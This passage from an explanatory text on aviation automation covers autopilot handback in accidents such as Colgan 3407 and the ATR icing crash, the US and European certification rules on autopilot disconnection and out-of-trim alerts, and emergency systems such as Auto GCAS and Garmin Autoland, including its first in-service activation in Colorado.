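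The NTSB's *Failures of Aircraft Maker, French and American Civil Aviation Authorities* (1996), a press release, attributes the loss of control to a sudden and unexpected movement of an aileron. Air flowing over a deflected aileron normally pushes it back towards neutral, and the pilot or autopilot has to hold it against that force. A ridge of ice had built up behind the part of the wing that the de-icing system could clear, and it disturbed the airflow so much that the force reversed and pulled the aileron further out. An autopilot motor strong enough for normal flight may be too weak to hold an aileron against this reversed force. If it is, the pilots have to take over when the aircraft is already rolling.

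This accident differs from the worked example because ice can build up slowly without the force on the aileron increasing at the same rate. If that force stays almost normal until the airflow separates, the autopilot has little to correct and so masks little. A pilot flying by hand might have felt the ailerons become lighter or start to twitch, but perhaps only moments before the roll. A warning based on how much force the autopilot applies would probably be less useful for this kind of failure than for a failed engine.

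The NTSB traced the accident's wider causes to failures by the manufacturer, ATR, and by the French and American authorities. The French authority and ATR petitioned the board to reconsider its full report on the accident, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996). American Eagle opposed the French petition and a pilots' union opposed ATR's, according to the NTSB's reply.

### Colgan Air 3407

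On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 from Newark was approaching Buffalo with 49 people on board. The autopilot was holding 2,300 feet, but the aircraft had no autothrust, so the captain was controlling the engines himself. He was flying too fast for his distance from the runway and had to slow down quickly. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reconstructs the last minute.

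| Time (Eastern) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:16:00 | about 180 | The captain reduces power almost to idle. |
| 22:16:09 | – | A red and black bar marking the stall-warning speed begins to rise on the airspeed displays. |
| 22:16:21 | 145 | The first officer confirms that the landing gear is down. |
| 22:16:27 | 131 | The stall warning starts and the autopilot disconnects. The captain pulls back. |
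| 22:16:34 | about 100 | The aircraft has stalled, and an automatic system pushes the control columns forward. |
| 22:16:40 | – | The system pushes forward again. |
| 22:16:50 | – | The system pushes forward a third time. |
| 22:16:54 | – | The cockpit recording ends as the aircraft hits a house. |

As the aircraft slowed from 180 to 131 knots, its wing needed a lift coefficient about 1.9 times as large to keep it level. The autopilot provided much of the increase by raising the nose. In the 18 seconds before the stall warning, the pitch went from 3 to 9 degrees and the autopilot moved the trim from 1 to 7 degrees nose-up, while the altitude stayed the same.

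On the Q400, the autopilot disconnects when the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates both control columns, activates. This disconnection did not make the aircraft lurch. The force needed to hold the column was probably less than 2 pounds (about 1 kilogram), because the trim was supplying the correction and stayed where it was. This was dangerous because the captain needed to push the column forward. In the NTSB's simulations, holding it still and adding power let the aircraft keep pitching up until it stalled.

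The aircraft was not about to stall. Because of the icing conditions, the crew had set a switch that made the stall warning start about 15 knots earlier than usual, which left a margin of 20 to 22 knots. Within a second the captain pulled back with a force of 37 pounds (17 kilograms), which raised the load factor to about 1.4. The stall speed rises with the load factor $n$:

$$V_s(n) = V_s(1)\,\sqrt{n}$$

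The aircraft's normal stall speed of about 110 knots rises to about 130 knots at 1.4 g, and the aircraft had slowed to 125 knots. Ice had little effect on its performance, and the pull caused the stall.

The aircraft rolled 45 degrees to the left and then 105 degrees to the right. Each time the automatic system pushed the column forward, the captain pulled against it with forces of 41, 90 and finally 160 pounds (73 kilograms). The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which increased the stall speed further. Everyone on board and one person in the house died.

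#### Startle, monitoring, fatigue and training

The NTSB concluded that the captain's control inputs did not match his training and were "consistent with startle and confusion". It suggested that his hands may have been resting on or near the column, and that the first pull may have been a rough grab when the stick shaker startled him. The timing fits that account, but he was still pulling, and much harder, more than 20 seconds later, which startle alone does not explain well. Confusion better explains the later pulls. Neither pilot mentioned the airspeed after the stall warning began, and the captain never silenced the autopilot's disconnection horn.

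Poor monitoring explains why the warning surprised the crew. Neither pilot reacted to the rising bar for 18 seconds. The first officer spent most of that time on the landing gear, propellers, radio and flaps, which drew her eyes away from the airspeed. The NTSB could not establish where the captain was looking. The pilots had chatted about unrelated matters during the descent, which delayed their checklists, but they stopped about two minutes before the bar appeared.

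They had also planned to land at 118 knots, the correct speed for an aircraft without ice. With the switch in its icing position, the speed should have been 138 knots. The stall warning was set to start at 131 knots, so slowing to the planned speed would have triggered it.

A month later, another Colgan crew made much the same mistake on a night approach to Burlington, Vermont, forgetting the switch and not noticing that the stall warning was approaching. When the stick shaker activated, the captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed safely. This shows that a lapse in monitoring did not make the earlier crash inevitable. But the Burlington captain was already flying by hand, so she did not have to take over from an autopilot when the stick shaker activated. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the handback from differences between the pilots.

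Both Colgan 3407 pilots had slept badly, partly in the airline's crew room, and the captain had been awake for at least 15 hours. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired them but could not determine how much it contributed. The pilots had done other tasks competently that evening, and there was no finding that fatigue caused the similar lapse at Burlington.

Training is a more specific explanation for why the captain pulled back on the column. Colgan's pilots practised recovering at the first sign of a stall, without an autopilot disconnection or any surprise, and instructors told them to stay within 100 feet of their altitude. A pilot who has learned not to lose height may be reluctant to lower the nose. Most of the pilots interviewed had never seen a demonstration of the system that pushes the column forward. One examiner who demonstrated it said most pilots tried to override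 it, so the captain's resistance was not unusual.

Still, the standard recovery required some forward pressure, and the captain had practised it several times at Colgan with no recorded problems. At an earlier airline he had received unsatisfactory grades for the same exercise before passing. The NTSB noted that he had long been weak at instrument flying and had relied heavily on the autopilot. Startle may explain his first second on the controls, but his training and skills probably mattered more after that.

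### Warning about the autopilot's effort

The pilots of Colgan 3407 could have seen the problem on their ordinary instruments, which showed the speed, the pitch and the rising bar. The NTSB thought they needed an audible warning before the stick shaker, because a busy pilot may not look at the right part of the display, and it recommended requiring one. A warning based only on the force the autopilot was holding would not have sounded, because the trim had taken over nearly all of that force. Monitoring how far and how fast the trim had moved would have been more useful.

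On China Airlines 006, the best early signal was how far the autopilot had turned the wheel. An alarm set to sound at 15 degrees would have gone off before 10:13:10, at least 100 seconds before the captain disengaged the autopilot and while the wings were still within about 3 degrees of level. An alarm that predicted when the autopilot would reach its limit would have been less accurate. Based on how fast the wheel had been moving, it would have predicted at 10:13:10 that the limit was about 7 seconds away, but the autopilot actually took 33 seconds to reach it. An early alarm would have done no harm on this flight, but frequent early alarms in turbulence would teach crews to ignore them. The out-of-trim alerts that regulators later introduced address the same problem.

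### Control effort in a learned controller

A learned controller that moves physical controls can mask a problem in the same way. Imagine a drone flown by a neural network that engineers have trained in simulation on many kinds of damage. One propeller chips, so the network runs that motor faster and the drone continues in a straight line. Nothing in its path shows the damage. A separate monitor could compare the motor command $u$ with the command $\hat{u}$ that an undamaged drone would need for the same manoeuvre. The share of the spare power already in use is

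$$r = \frac{u - \hat{u}}{u_{\max} - \hat{u}}$$

where $u_{\max}$ is full power. If a healthy motor would need 60% power and the damaged one is running at 80%, then $r$ is 0.5. Half of the reserve is gone, even though the drone is flying perfectly.

This does not require understanding the network's internal workings, and it measures something different from the network's confidence. A network can be very confident that 80% power is the right command, and be correct. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 was also steering in the right direction throughout, so a monitor that only checked whether its commands were sensible could easily have missed that it was running out of control authority.

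The method depends on a good estimate of $\hat{u}$, which is hardest to get in conditions the engineers did not foresee. It may also fail when a problem develops suddenly, as the aileron reversal did on the ATR. It is harder to apply to a learned system that produces decisions or text instead of control movements. Engineers could count how often such a system retries a step or corrects its own work, but it has no limit equivalent to full power that would show how close it is to failing.

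Designers also have to decide what happens to the correction at handback. On China Airlines 006, the correction for the failed engine disappeared within seconds, although the aircraft still needed it. On Colgan 3407, the nose-up trim stayed in place, although the pilot needed to lower the nose. If there is time, the controller can report the correction and the person can take it over gradually, as Boeing's rudder procedure allowed. If there is no time, it is probably safer to keep a correction that opposes a lasting fault, such as a dead engine, and remove one that is pushing the system towards its limit.

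## Certification rules for autopilot disconnection

Regulators limit how roughly an autopilot may hand control back to the pilots. The US limits are in section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight guidance system*, which covers the autopilot, autothrust and flight director on airliners and many business jets. American and European regulators developed this rule together with its European counterpart, CS 25.1329. According to the preamble to the US version, the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the two have the same effect even where the wording differs.

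In June 2026, the US rule still had the text adopted in 2006. The advisory circular that explains it describes one way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others. The FAA lists the current edition as active under the title *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). Change 1, issued in 2016, removed references to an obsolete landing system and changed the term for the pilot who isn't flying. It did not change the guidance on disconnection.

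### How large a disturbance the rule allows

The term "transient" covers a lurch caused by the autopilot releasing the controls, but not anything caused by the crew or the weather, such as a roll from a gust at the moment of disconnection.

A **minor transient** would not significantly reduce safety margins, and responding to it is well within the crew's capabilities. It may slightly increase their workload or cause some physical discomfort in the cabin.

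A **significant transient** may significantly reduce safety margins and cause non-fatal injuries. But the crew must be able to keep the aircraft in its normal flight envelope, or return it there, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Control forces must stay below a fixed limit, and the recovery must not involve accelerations or attitudes that could further endanger people on board.

Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected to including injuries in the definition because specialists could interpret the term in very different ways. The FAA kept the reference to injuries. It had taken the wording from its existing definitions of minor and major system failures so that the outcome would depend less on individual specialists' judgement.

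The size of transient that the rule allows depends on the conditions in which a function disengages.

| Class of condition | Examples | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | All systems that affect the aircraft's performance are working; light to moderate winds, gusts and turbulence; most icing | Minor |
| Rare normal | Asymmetric icing; icing from unusually large drops | Significant |
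| Non-normal | Failures, such as the loss of an engine | Significant |

Most icing therefore falls under the stricter limit. The FAA moved large-drop icing into the rare normal class in 2014. When a member of the public raised the problem of ice masking poor handling, the FAA replied that an autopilot would have to meet the transient limits anyway.

The classes involve some judgement, as the FAA acknowledges, and the same weather can affect two aircraft models very differently. The classes also rely on engineers anticipating the conditions in which an autopilot might disconnect, which is harder for a system built with machine learning.

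### Disconnect buttons and alerts

Each pilot must have a button on the control wheel or sidestick that disconnects the autopilot, and another on the thrust levers for the autothrust. The FAA wants pilots to be able to find the autopilot button without looking. Manufacturers must assess what would happen if the system failed to disconnect when a pilot commanded it.

An autopilot disconnection requires a warning, which EASA defines as an alert for conditions that need the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. An autothrust disconnection requires a caution, which is for conditions that need immediate awareness but allow a later response. Both alerts must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

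The requirement for a disconnection warning came from Europe. The US rule did not include one before 2006, as a joint working group noted in its report on an FAA task titled *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* (1997). The group adopted the European requirement and chose the lower grade of alert for autothrust disconnection because a crew doesn't normally have to change the thrust immediately.

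The rule is less clear about partial disconnections like the one on Aeroflot 593, where the autopilot stopped controlling the ailerons but still controlled the elevator. It requires a warning after "disengagement of the autopilot" but does not mention an autopilot that stops controlling only one axis. Under the FAA circular, which addresses part of the problem, a single switch should engage both pitch and roll, and each needs its own indication if the crew can engage them separately.

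### Pushing against an engaged autopilot

The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot applies force against it. The working group thought it unwise to prohibit such overrides altogether, because a crew might need them as a last resort if something failed.

The French manufacturer Dassault disagreed with treating a pilot's override of the autopilot as a normal event, arguing that pilots are responsible for knowing their systems and following the correct procedures. The FAA replied that several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years had begun with such an override. Pilots might override the autopilot to avoid another aircraft, or to "assist" it when it seems too slow. Because the FAA treats overrides as normal events, a disconnection caused by one must produce no more than a minor transient in normal conditions.

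A gentle, continuous push on the controls can be more dangerous than a hard one. If the autopilot is holding altitude and a pilot pushes the nose down with too little force to disconnect it, the automatic trim may respond by moving increasingly nose-up. The trim is still in that position when the autopilot disconnects, so the aircraft pitches up. The FAA says the trim should not run against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion after disconnection.

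The FAA cites two accidents that involved conflicts between crew and automation. Conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, which killed 264 people. In 1996 an American Airlines MD-11 was descending on autopilot when the captain told the first officer to reduce the rate of descent. An abrupt pitch upset of 2.3 g followed, injuring four people. The NTSB then recommended that new autopilots be designed to prevent upsets when pilots move the controls.

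### From a slow roll to a new rule

For decades the FAA certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload but left them fully responsible for the flight path. Its guidance, *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968), called for at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. The FAA assumed the crew would notice a problem through their training and procedures, a dedicated failure alert, or natural cues such as a change in attitude or engine noise.

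An incident in 1991 cast doubt on this. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, an FAA policy statement from 2001 (ANM-99-01), describes a large aircraft that was cruising at 31,000 feet when the failure lights for its inertial navigation system came on. The crew checked their instruments and found that they were in a steep right bank. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. It landed safely and nobody was hurt. Investigators found that an autopilot fault could roll an aircraft so slowly that the crew might barely feel it.

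The policy statement doesn't name the flight, but it was probably the Evergreen International Boeing 747 that the working group lists under 12 December 1991 at Thunder Bay, Ontario. The NTSB recommended new guidance on autopilot failures that change an aircraft's attitude imperceptibly. The preamble to the 2006 rule attributes this recommendation to the Nagoya crash of 1994, but the recommendation is numbered A-92-035, so the NTSB probably made it in 1992, two years earlier.

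In 1994 the FAA set up a team of specialists from its own staff, the European authorities and universities to look beyond the label of "flightcrew error". The team published its report in June 1996. According to the FAA, it identified three problems with autopilots:

- Pilots and autopilots could together put an aircraft dangerously out of trim.
- Some autopilots could fly at hazardous speeds or attempt manoeuvres that a pilot would not expect.
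- Flight manuals did not explain the capabilities and limits of autopilots well enough.

In 1997, the FAA asked the working group to rewrite the rule within 18 months. The FAA received the group's recommendations in April 2002, and the new rule took effect in May 2006, more than 14 years after the slow roll. ANM-99-01 served as interim guidance for part of that time.

The working group listed eleven accidents and incidents that its proposals might have prevented or made less serious, including China Airlines 006 and the ATR crash at Roselawn, but stressed that this assessment was very subjective. The new rule applies only to new designs and some significant changes to existing ones, so it did not affect aircraft already flying. A manufacturer making a significant change can still avoid a requirement by showing that compliance would be impractical. The FAA calculated that the rule would justify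 its costs if it prevented seven accidents over 34 years.

### Warning the crew that the aircraft is out of trim

The FAA's circular includes an alert for a badly out-of-trim aircraft, which the FAA calls "bark before bite". The rule only limits the transient. Although the alert doesn't reduce how much the aircraft rolls or pitches when the autopilot disconnects, a pilot who expects the movement doesn't need exceptional alertness to control it.

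The FAA asks manufacturers to consider an alert in three situations:

- The autopilot is holding a continuous roll command, perhaps because of uneven ice, fuel or thrust.
- It is holding a continuous pitch command, perhaps because the automatic trim has failed.
- The aircraft has gone beyond the bank or pitch angles that the autopilot would deliberately command.

The out-of-trim alert should come before the aircraft reaches a state that would take exceptional skill or alertness to handle. Whenever possible, the FAA wants it to leave the crew time to correct the problem by changing the thrust, setting the trim or disconnecting the autopilot. The FAA prefers an autopilot to stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim, but if a design disconnects in that state, the alert has to come first, with enough margin for the crew to act. No alert is needed when an autopilot puts the aircraft out of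 trim on purpose, for example by adding nose-up trim before landing.

The policy statement also suggested considering an alert at low speeds, for example below 1.2 times the stall speed. The stall speed on Colgan 3407 was about 110 knots, so that alert would have sounded at about 132 knots. With the icing switch on, the stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected at 131 knots. The aircraft was losing more than 2 knots every second, so the crew would have had less than half a second of warning. The alert would have needed a higher threshold on that flight to meet the policy's broader aim of alerting crews before the autopilot disconnects near a stall warning.

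### Should a failing autopilot stay on long enough to warn the crew?

The FAA's first draft of the policy, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999), called for an alert before conditions led to "an automatic disconnect, unsafe attitude, or stall warning". Read literally, the draft barred an autopilot from disconnecting by itself without first sounding an alert.

Five parties, some apparently from industry, commented on the draft, but the FAA did not name them. Several pointed out that the autopilot would have to stay engaged for some time after a monitor had detected a failure. They considered this unsafe in almost all cases, because the failure would keep affecting the aircraft. If a faulty motor is driving the ailerons the wrong way, for example, every extra second makes the bank steeper. They also feared frequent nuisance alerts, since some of the listed conditions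 occur within the normal flight envelope.

The FAA agreed that the draft needed clarification. The final version exempts faults that require immediate disconnection, such as a failure in the autopilot's processor or one of its motors. An advance alert is appropriate only for conditions that persist or build up over time, or that would not make the autopilot disconnect. The FAA's example is an autopilot that has been close to its maximum roll authority for a set period.

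A simple calculation shows why the distinction works. Suppose the autopilot can supply a maximum correction $A$, and the correction it needs grows at a steady rate $r$. The alert sounds once the correction has stayed above a fraction $\theta$ of the maximum for a time $\tau$, a delay that filters out brief peaks in turbulence. The warning time before the autopilot reaches its limit is then

$$t_w = \frac{(1-\theta)\,A}{r} - \tau$$

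In the invented icing example from the previous section, the autopilot's limit was 60,000 newton-metres and the ice added 6,000 every minute. With a threshold of 70% and a delay of 10 seconds, the crew gets 170 seconds of warning. If a fault uses up the autopilot's whole authority in one second, the formula gives a negative warning time, meaning the autopilot reaches its limit before the alert. Without the delay, the crew would get only 0.3 seconds of warning, too little for a pilot to do anything useful.

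The formula also shows why nuisance alerts are hard to avoid. A lower threshold or a shorter delay gives more warning of a real problem but lets more harmless corrections trigger the alert. The FAA let manufacturers choose the thresholds and told them to do so carefully. That is reasonable given how much aircraft differ, but two certified autopilots may therefore give very different amounts of warning.

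Two other objections concerned the policy as a whole. One commenter called it "rulemaking by policy", and the FAA answered that existing regulations already covered everything in it. Another said that crews might come to depend on the alerts and monitor the aircraft less. The FAA replied that the alerts, like existing warnings about terrain and engine failures, support a vigilant crew and don't replace one. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which was about how pilots would behave in practice. But pilots had already missed slow changes without such alerts, so the FAA had good reason to add them.

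### Air France 447 under the 2006 rule

The 2006 rule did not apply to the A330, which was already in airline service in 2003, but the handback on Air France 447 would probably have met most of it. The loss of all three airspeeds was a failure, so the rule would have allowed a significant transient. According to the BEA's simulation, the actual transient was much smaller. The required light and sound announced the disconnection, and the aircraft's state did not require exceptional skill or strength from the pilots.

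The limit on transients is still valuable because it gives a confused crew time to think. But the definitions are based on how hard the aircraft is to control for a pilot who already knows which way to move the stick. The rule is also written for a pilot who responds to a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time", although surprise can delay that response.

Controls, indications and alerts must minimise errors and confusion about the behaviour of the flight guidance system, which is the closest the rules come to requiring that pilots understand it. This would cover the flight director, but the FAA accepts the appearance of the bars as a sufficient sign that the flight director is engaged, and accepts vertical speed as its starting mode. The misleading bars on Air France 447 came back in that mode. The circular also calls for clear announcements of important mode changes and suggests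 boxing or flashing the new mode for about ten seconds. A pilot struggling with the roll while several alarms sound could easily miss that.

The clause also doesn't clearly cover the cause of a disconnection, such as ice in the probes. EASA's general rule on alerts, in its 2011 form, goes further by requiring alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do. A strict reading might require a message such as "airspeed unreliable". On a looser reading, the messages on Air France 447 would have complied, because each correctly identified one consequence of the fault. EASA's guidance also says that the failure of one sensor among several may not need an alert, which is sensible for a single probe but doesn't address all of them icing up together.

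Regulators could test crews' understanding directly. A manufacturer could put crews in a simulator without telling them what will fail, disconnect the autopilot, and ask them a minute later why it disconnected. Many existing designs might do badly on this test. A poor result would show the manufacturer which failures crews could not identify from the displays, while there was still time to change them. It would not prove that an aircraft was unsafe, because four of the thirteen other crews with iced probes never recognised that their airspeed was unreliable, yet they kept control.

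## Systems that take control in an emergency

The rules on autopilot disconnection assume that someone in the cockpit can take over. A fighter pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn can't, and neither can the only pilot of a small aircraft after a heart attack. Other pilots, like the crew of Eastern 401, could take over but don't know they need to. Engineers have therefore built systems that take control from the pilot and return it when the danger is over.

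The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the F-16 fighter for a few seconds at a time to keep it from hitting the ground. Garmin Autoland, a system for small aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there and lands.

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force began retrofitting it in September 2014. Two more F-16 pilots died in the last two months of that year, one after becoming disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other after losing his bearings on a landing approach.

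The system repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, by rolling to wings level and then pulling up at about 5 g.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights, adding a margin for errors.
3. If the path clears the ground with time to spare, it does nothing.
4. If there is almost no time left, it takes control and flies the recovery.
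5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it gives control back to the pilot.

The real system uses a detailed model of the aircraft, but a simple version shows how the timing works. For an aircraft diving at an angle $\gamma$ and a speed $V$ towards flat ground, the height needed for a recovery is roughly

$$h_{\min} = V t_r \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{g(n-1)}\,(1-\cos\gamma) + b$$

The first term is the height lost in the time $t_r$ that it takes to roll level and build up g. The second is the height lost in a pull-up at load factor $n$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, and $b$ is a safety margin. At a height $h$, the time left before the recovery has to start is

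$$t_a = \frac{h - h_{\min}}{V\sin\gamma}$$

In an invented example, an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots). With two seconds to roll, a 5 g pull and a margin of 50 metres, it needs about 513 metres of height to recover.

| Height above the ground | Time left | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1,025 m | 4.1 seconds | The last useful moment for a warning, if the pilot takes 4.1 seconds to respond |
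| 700 m | 1.5 seconds | The earliest moment at which pilots would accept an automatic recovery |
| 513 m | 0 | The last moment at which a recovery works |

Surprised airline pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond in the stall experiment by Landman and colleagues. The usual nuisance criterion for the F-16 is 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with more than 1.5 seconds left interrupts pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

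A warning has to leave time for a person to react, so in this dive it would sound at more than 1,000 metres. Fighter pilots dive at targets, so they would hear it during many safe attacks. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start when a warning would come too late. It also works when the pilot is unconscious.

#### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their three requirements, "do not impede" second and preventing crashes last. "Do no harm" means that the system must not endanger an aircraft that was safe without it. If its data look unreliable, it should not intervene, even though it may then miss a real emergency. "Do not impede" means that it must leave pilots free to fly their missions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for much of the Air Force's fighter fleet, expresses this as a requirement that the system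 activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

The order makes sense because the system is on during every flight and almost never needed. If it often pulled the nose up at the wrong moment, pilots would switch it off and lose its protection. Pilots can override it. Otherwise, it runs in the background and requires no action from the pilot, according to a Lockheed statement in Defence Blog.

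Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's latest count as 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may simply be older. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, though some cases leave little doubt. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one in which the system recovered the aircraft of a foreign trainee who had lost consciousness under high g. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, but a dozen saves can't support a claim that strong.

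Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot with the aircraft's wings level and nose up, at a safe height. A pilot who has just regained consciousness may still be confused, but has little to do in the first few seconds. The system keeps monitoring the aircraft after it returns control, so it can act again if the aircraft heads for the ground.

NASA has adapted the idea for small drones and light aircraft. They fly more slowly than an F-16, which leaves more time, but a light aircraft can't pull 5 g and may be unable to outclimb a ridge. Turning away may then be the better escape. Designers have to choose the manoeuvre and its timing to suit the aircraft, then measure how many collisions the system prevents and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

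### How Garmin Autoland works

On 25 October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Its pilots had not answered air traffic control for nearly four hours. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident directly inspired Autoland, a system made by the American avionics company Garmin. Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016. By the spring of 2019, it had completed 800 flights in a single model, the Piper M600, according to Twin & Turbine. Garmin obtained certification in 2020. Walsh reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) that more than 2,500 aircraft now have the system.

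Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. It can also start by itself, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three triggers:

- The cabin loses pressure.
- The aircraft flies so erratically that the autopilot has to level it and keep it level for a time.
- The pilot does nothing for a long time.

Autoland infers that the pilot is incapacitated from how the aircraft is flying and whether the pilot responds. AOPA's *Hands Off* describes a version in which the displays show "Are you alert?" and the system treats the pilot as incapacitated if nobody touches a button. A loss of cabin pressure first triggers an emergency descent. By default, the aircraft turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, and Autoland takes over there if nobody has cancelled the descent.

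Some airliners, including the Airbus A350, can also begin an emergency descent automatically if the crew does not respond to a loss of cabin pressure, but they do not then choose an airport and land.

People on board can stop an unwanted activation before Autoland starts to fly. They have up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, or two minutes after an automatic trigger. Autoland then sets the emergency code on the transponder, broadcasts a mayday and usually flies straight for 25 seconds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says these 25 seconds give controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way.

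#### Choosing a runway

Autoland considers airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter. The runway must have a published approach that uses satellite navigation. The software weights weather, terrain, fuel, runway length and other factors, then ranks the candidates in 0.8 seconds or less. Garmin's test pilots checked the choices. Engineers wrote the ranking rules, so they can in principle explain why the system chose one runway over another, unlike with a trained network.

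It is more likely to pick an airport with a control tower, but unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If the weather at the chosen airport becomes too bad, it searches for another.

#### What passengers and controllers learn

*Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021) reports that within 15 seconds, the cockpit screens and audio system begin to explain what is happening. Passengers see a simplified display with the route, the destination and the time to landing. The instructions include keeping hands and feet away from the controls, according to Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*. Passengers can also talk to controllers by following prompts on a touchscreen. After landing, a video shows them how to open the door.

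A synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation" and tells controllers the aircraft's registration, position, chosen runway and expected landing time. Near the airport, it repeats the message every 90 seconds.

Controllers can't give instructions to Autoland. It does not detect other aircraft or respond to the collision avoidance system that tells airliners to climb or descend. It may land against the direction of other traffic, and it will not break off the landing if something is blocking the runway. Older versions of the software may select a closed runway. If satellite navigation fails, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. When everything works, it lands, stops on the runway and, on some models, shuts down the engines.

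#### Taking control back

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with one press of the autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot key, and the display confirms the cancellation. According to Garmin's press release on AviationPros, *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*, the screen also shows passengers how to restart Autoland in case somebody pressed the button by accident. This is much better than the design of Eastern 401's L-1011, in which a light push on the column released altitude hold without a sound.

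A pilot who cancels Autoland has to take over whatever it was doing at that moment. This may be easy in cruise, but shortly before touchdown the aircraft is slow and close to the ground, on an approach the pilot didn't choose.

### The Colorado landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, the aircraft began an emergency descent, and then Autoland took over and landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) calls this the first activation in service. It was still the only one on record in October 2026, as Daleo noted in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026).

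The synthetic voice kept announcing that the pilots were incapacitated when neither was, and the local fire department was puzzled to find nobody who needed treatment, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said the pilots decided to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function." The company said the pilots monitored Autoland and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. This account comes only from the company, as the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight.

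The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB was collecting information to decide whether to investigate too. Neither appears to have published findings by mid-October 2026.

#### Should the pilots have taken over?

In *He Says, She Says*, Casey and Casey, two married flight instructors, disagree somewhat about the flight. Joe Casey has run thousands of training exercises on rapid loss of pressure. In his experience, the pilots who do best put on the mask, take hold of the controls and fly, while those who do worst start pressing buttons, often the wrong ones. He thinks this crew did a good job but didn't need saving, and he worries that other pilots will learn to turn to the automation first.

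Deanna Casey thinks the crew were right to leave the system on, though she doesn't think it was the only right choice. The system was already flying, and the pilots knew things about their situation that nobody on the ground did. She would probably have switched it off herself, and she expects future training to recommend that, because a pilot can choose the runway and talk to controllers.

His argument is weaker for the Colorado flight than for his training exercises. The pilots who did badly in the exercises were trying to program an autopilot under stress, but the Colorado crew had nothing to program. To take over, they would have had to fly by hand or set up the autopilot again, in cloud over mountains. Given how handbacks affected crews in earlier accidents, it isn't obvious that taking over would have been safer.

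Garmin did not design Autoland to replace a healthy crew. The automatic landing systems on airliners need two or three of each critical component, and that redundancy would have made Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. Garmin argued that a flight without a working pilot is already likely to end in disaster, and regulators accepted lower standards of reliability on that basis. If Autoland failed on one landing in a hundred, to take an invented figure, it would still be very valuable when the only pilot is unconscious, but it would be a poor substitute for two healthy pilots on an ordinary day.

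The Colorado flight was somewhere in between. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but a pilot in command may depart from the rules as far as an emergency requires. The manual did not mention that Autoland can't break off a landing, which a pilot supervising it would badly want to know. The Air Current suggests that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using the system, even if the pilots lacked the information to supervise it.

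#### The missing option

During the descent, Autoland controlled the radios as well as the aircraft. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, recorded one of the King Air's pilots saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Another voice replied that they couldn't switch frequencies without cancelling Autoland. Meanwhile, the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport for it.

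Garmin designed the cockpit for frightened passengers, who should not touch much, and thought less about what a conscious pilot might want. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* describes the crew as "passengers by choice", but their only choice was between giving up the radio and taking back the whole aircraft.

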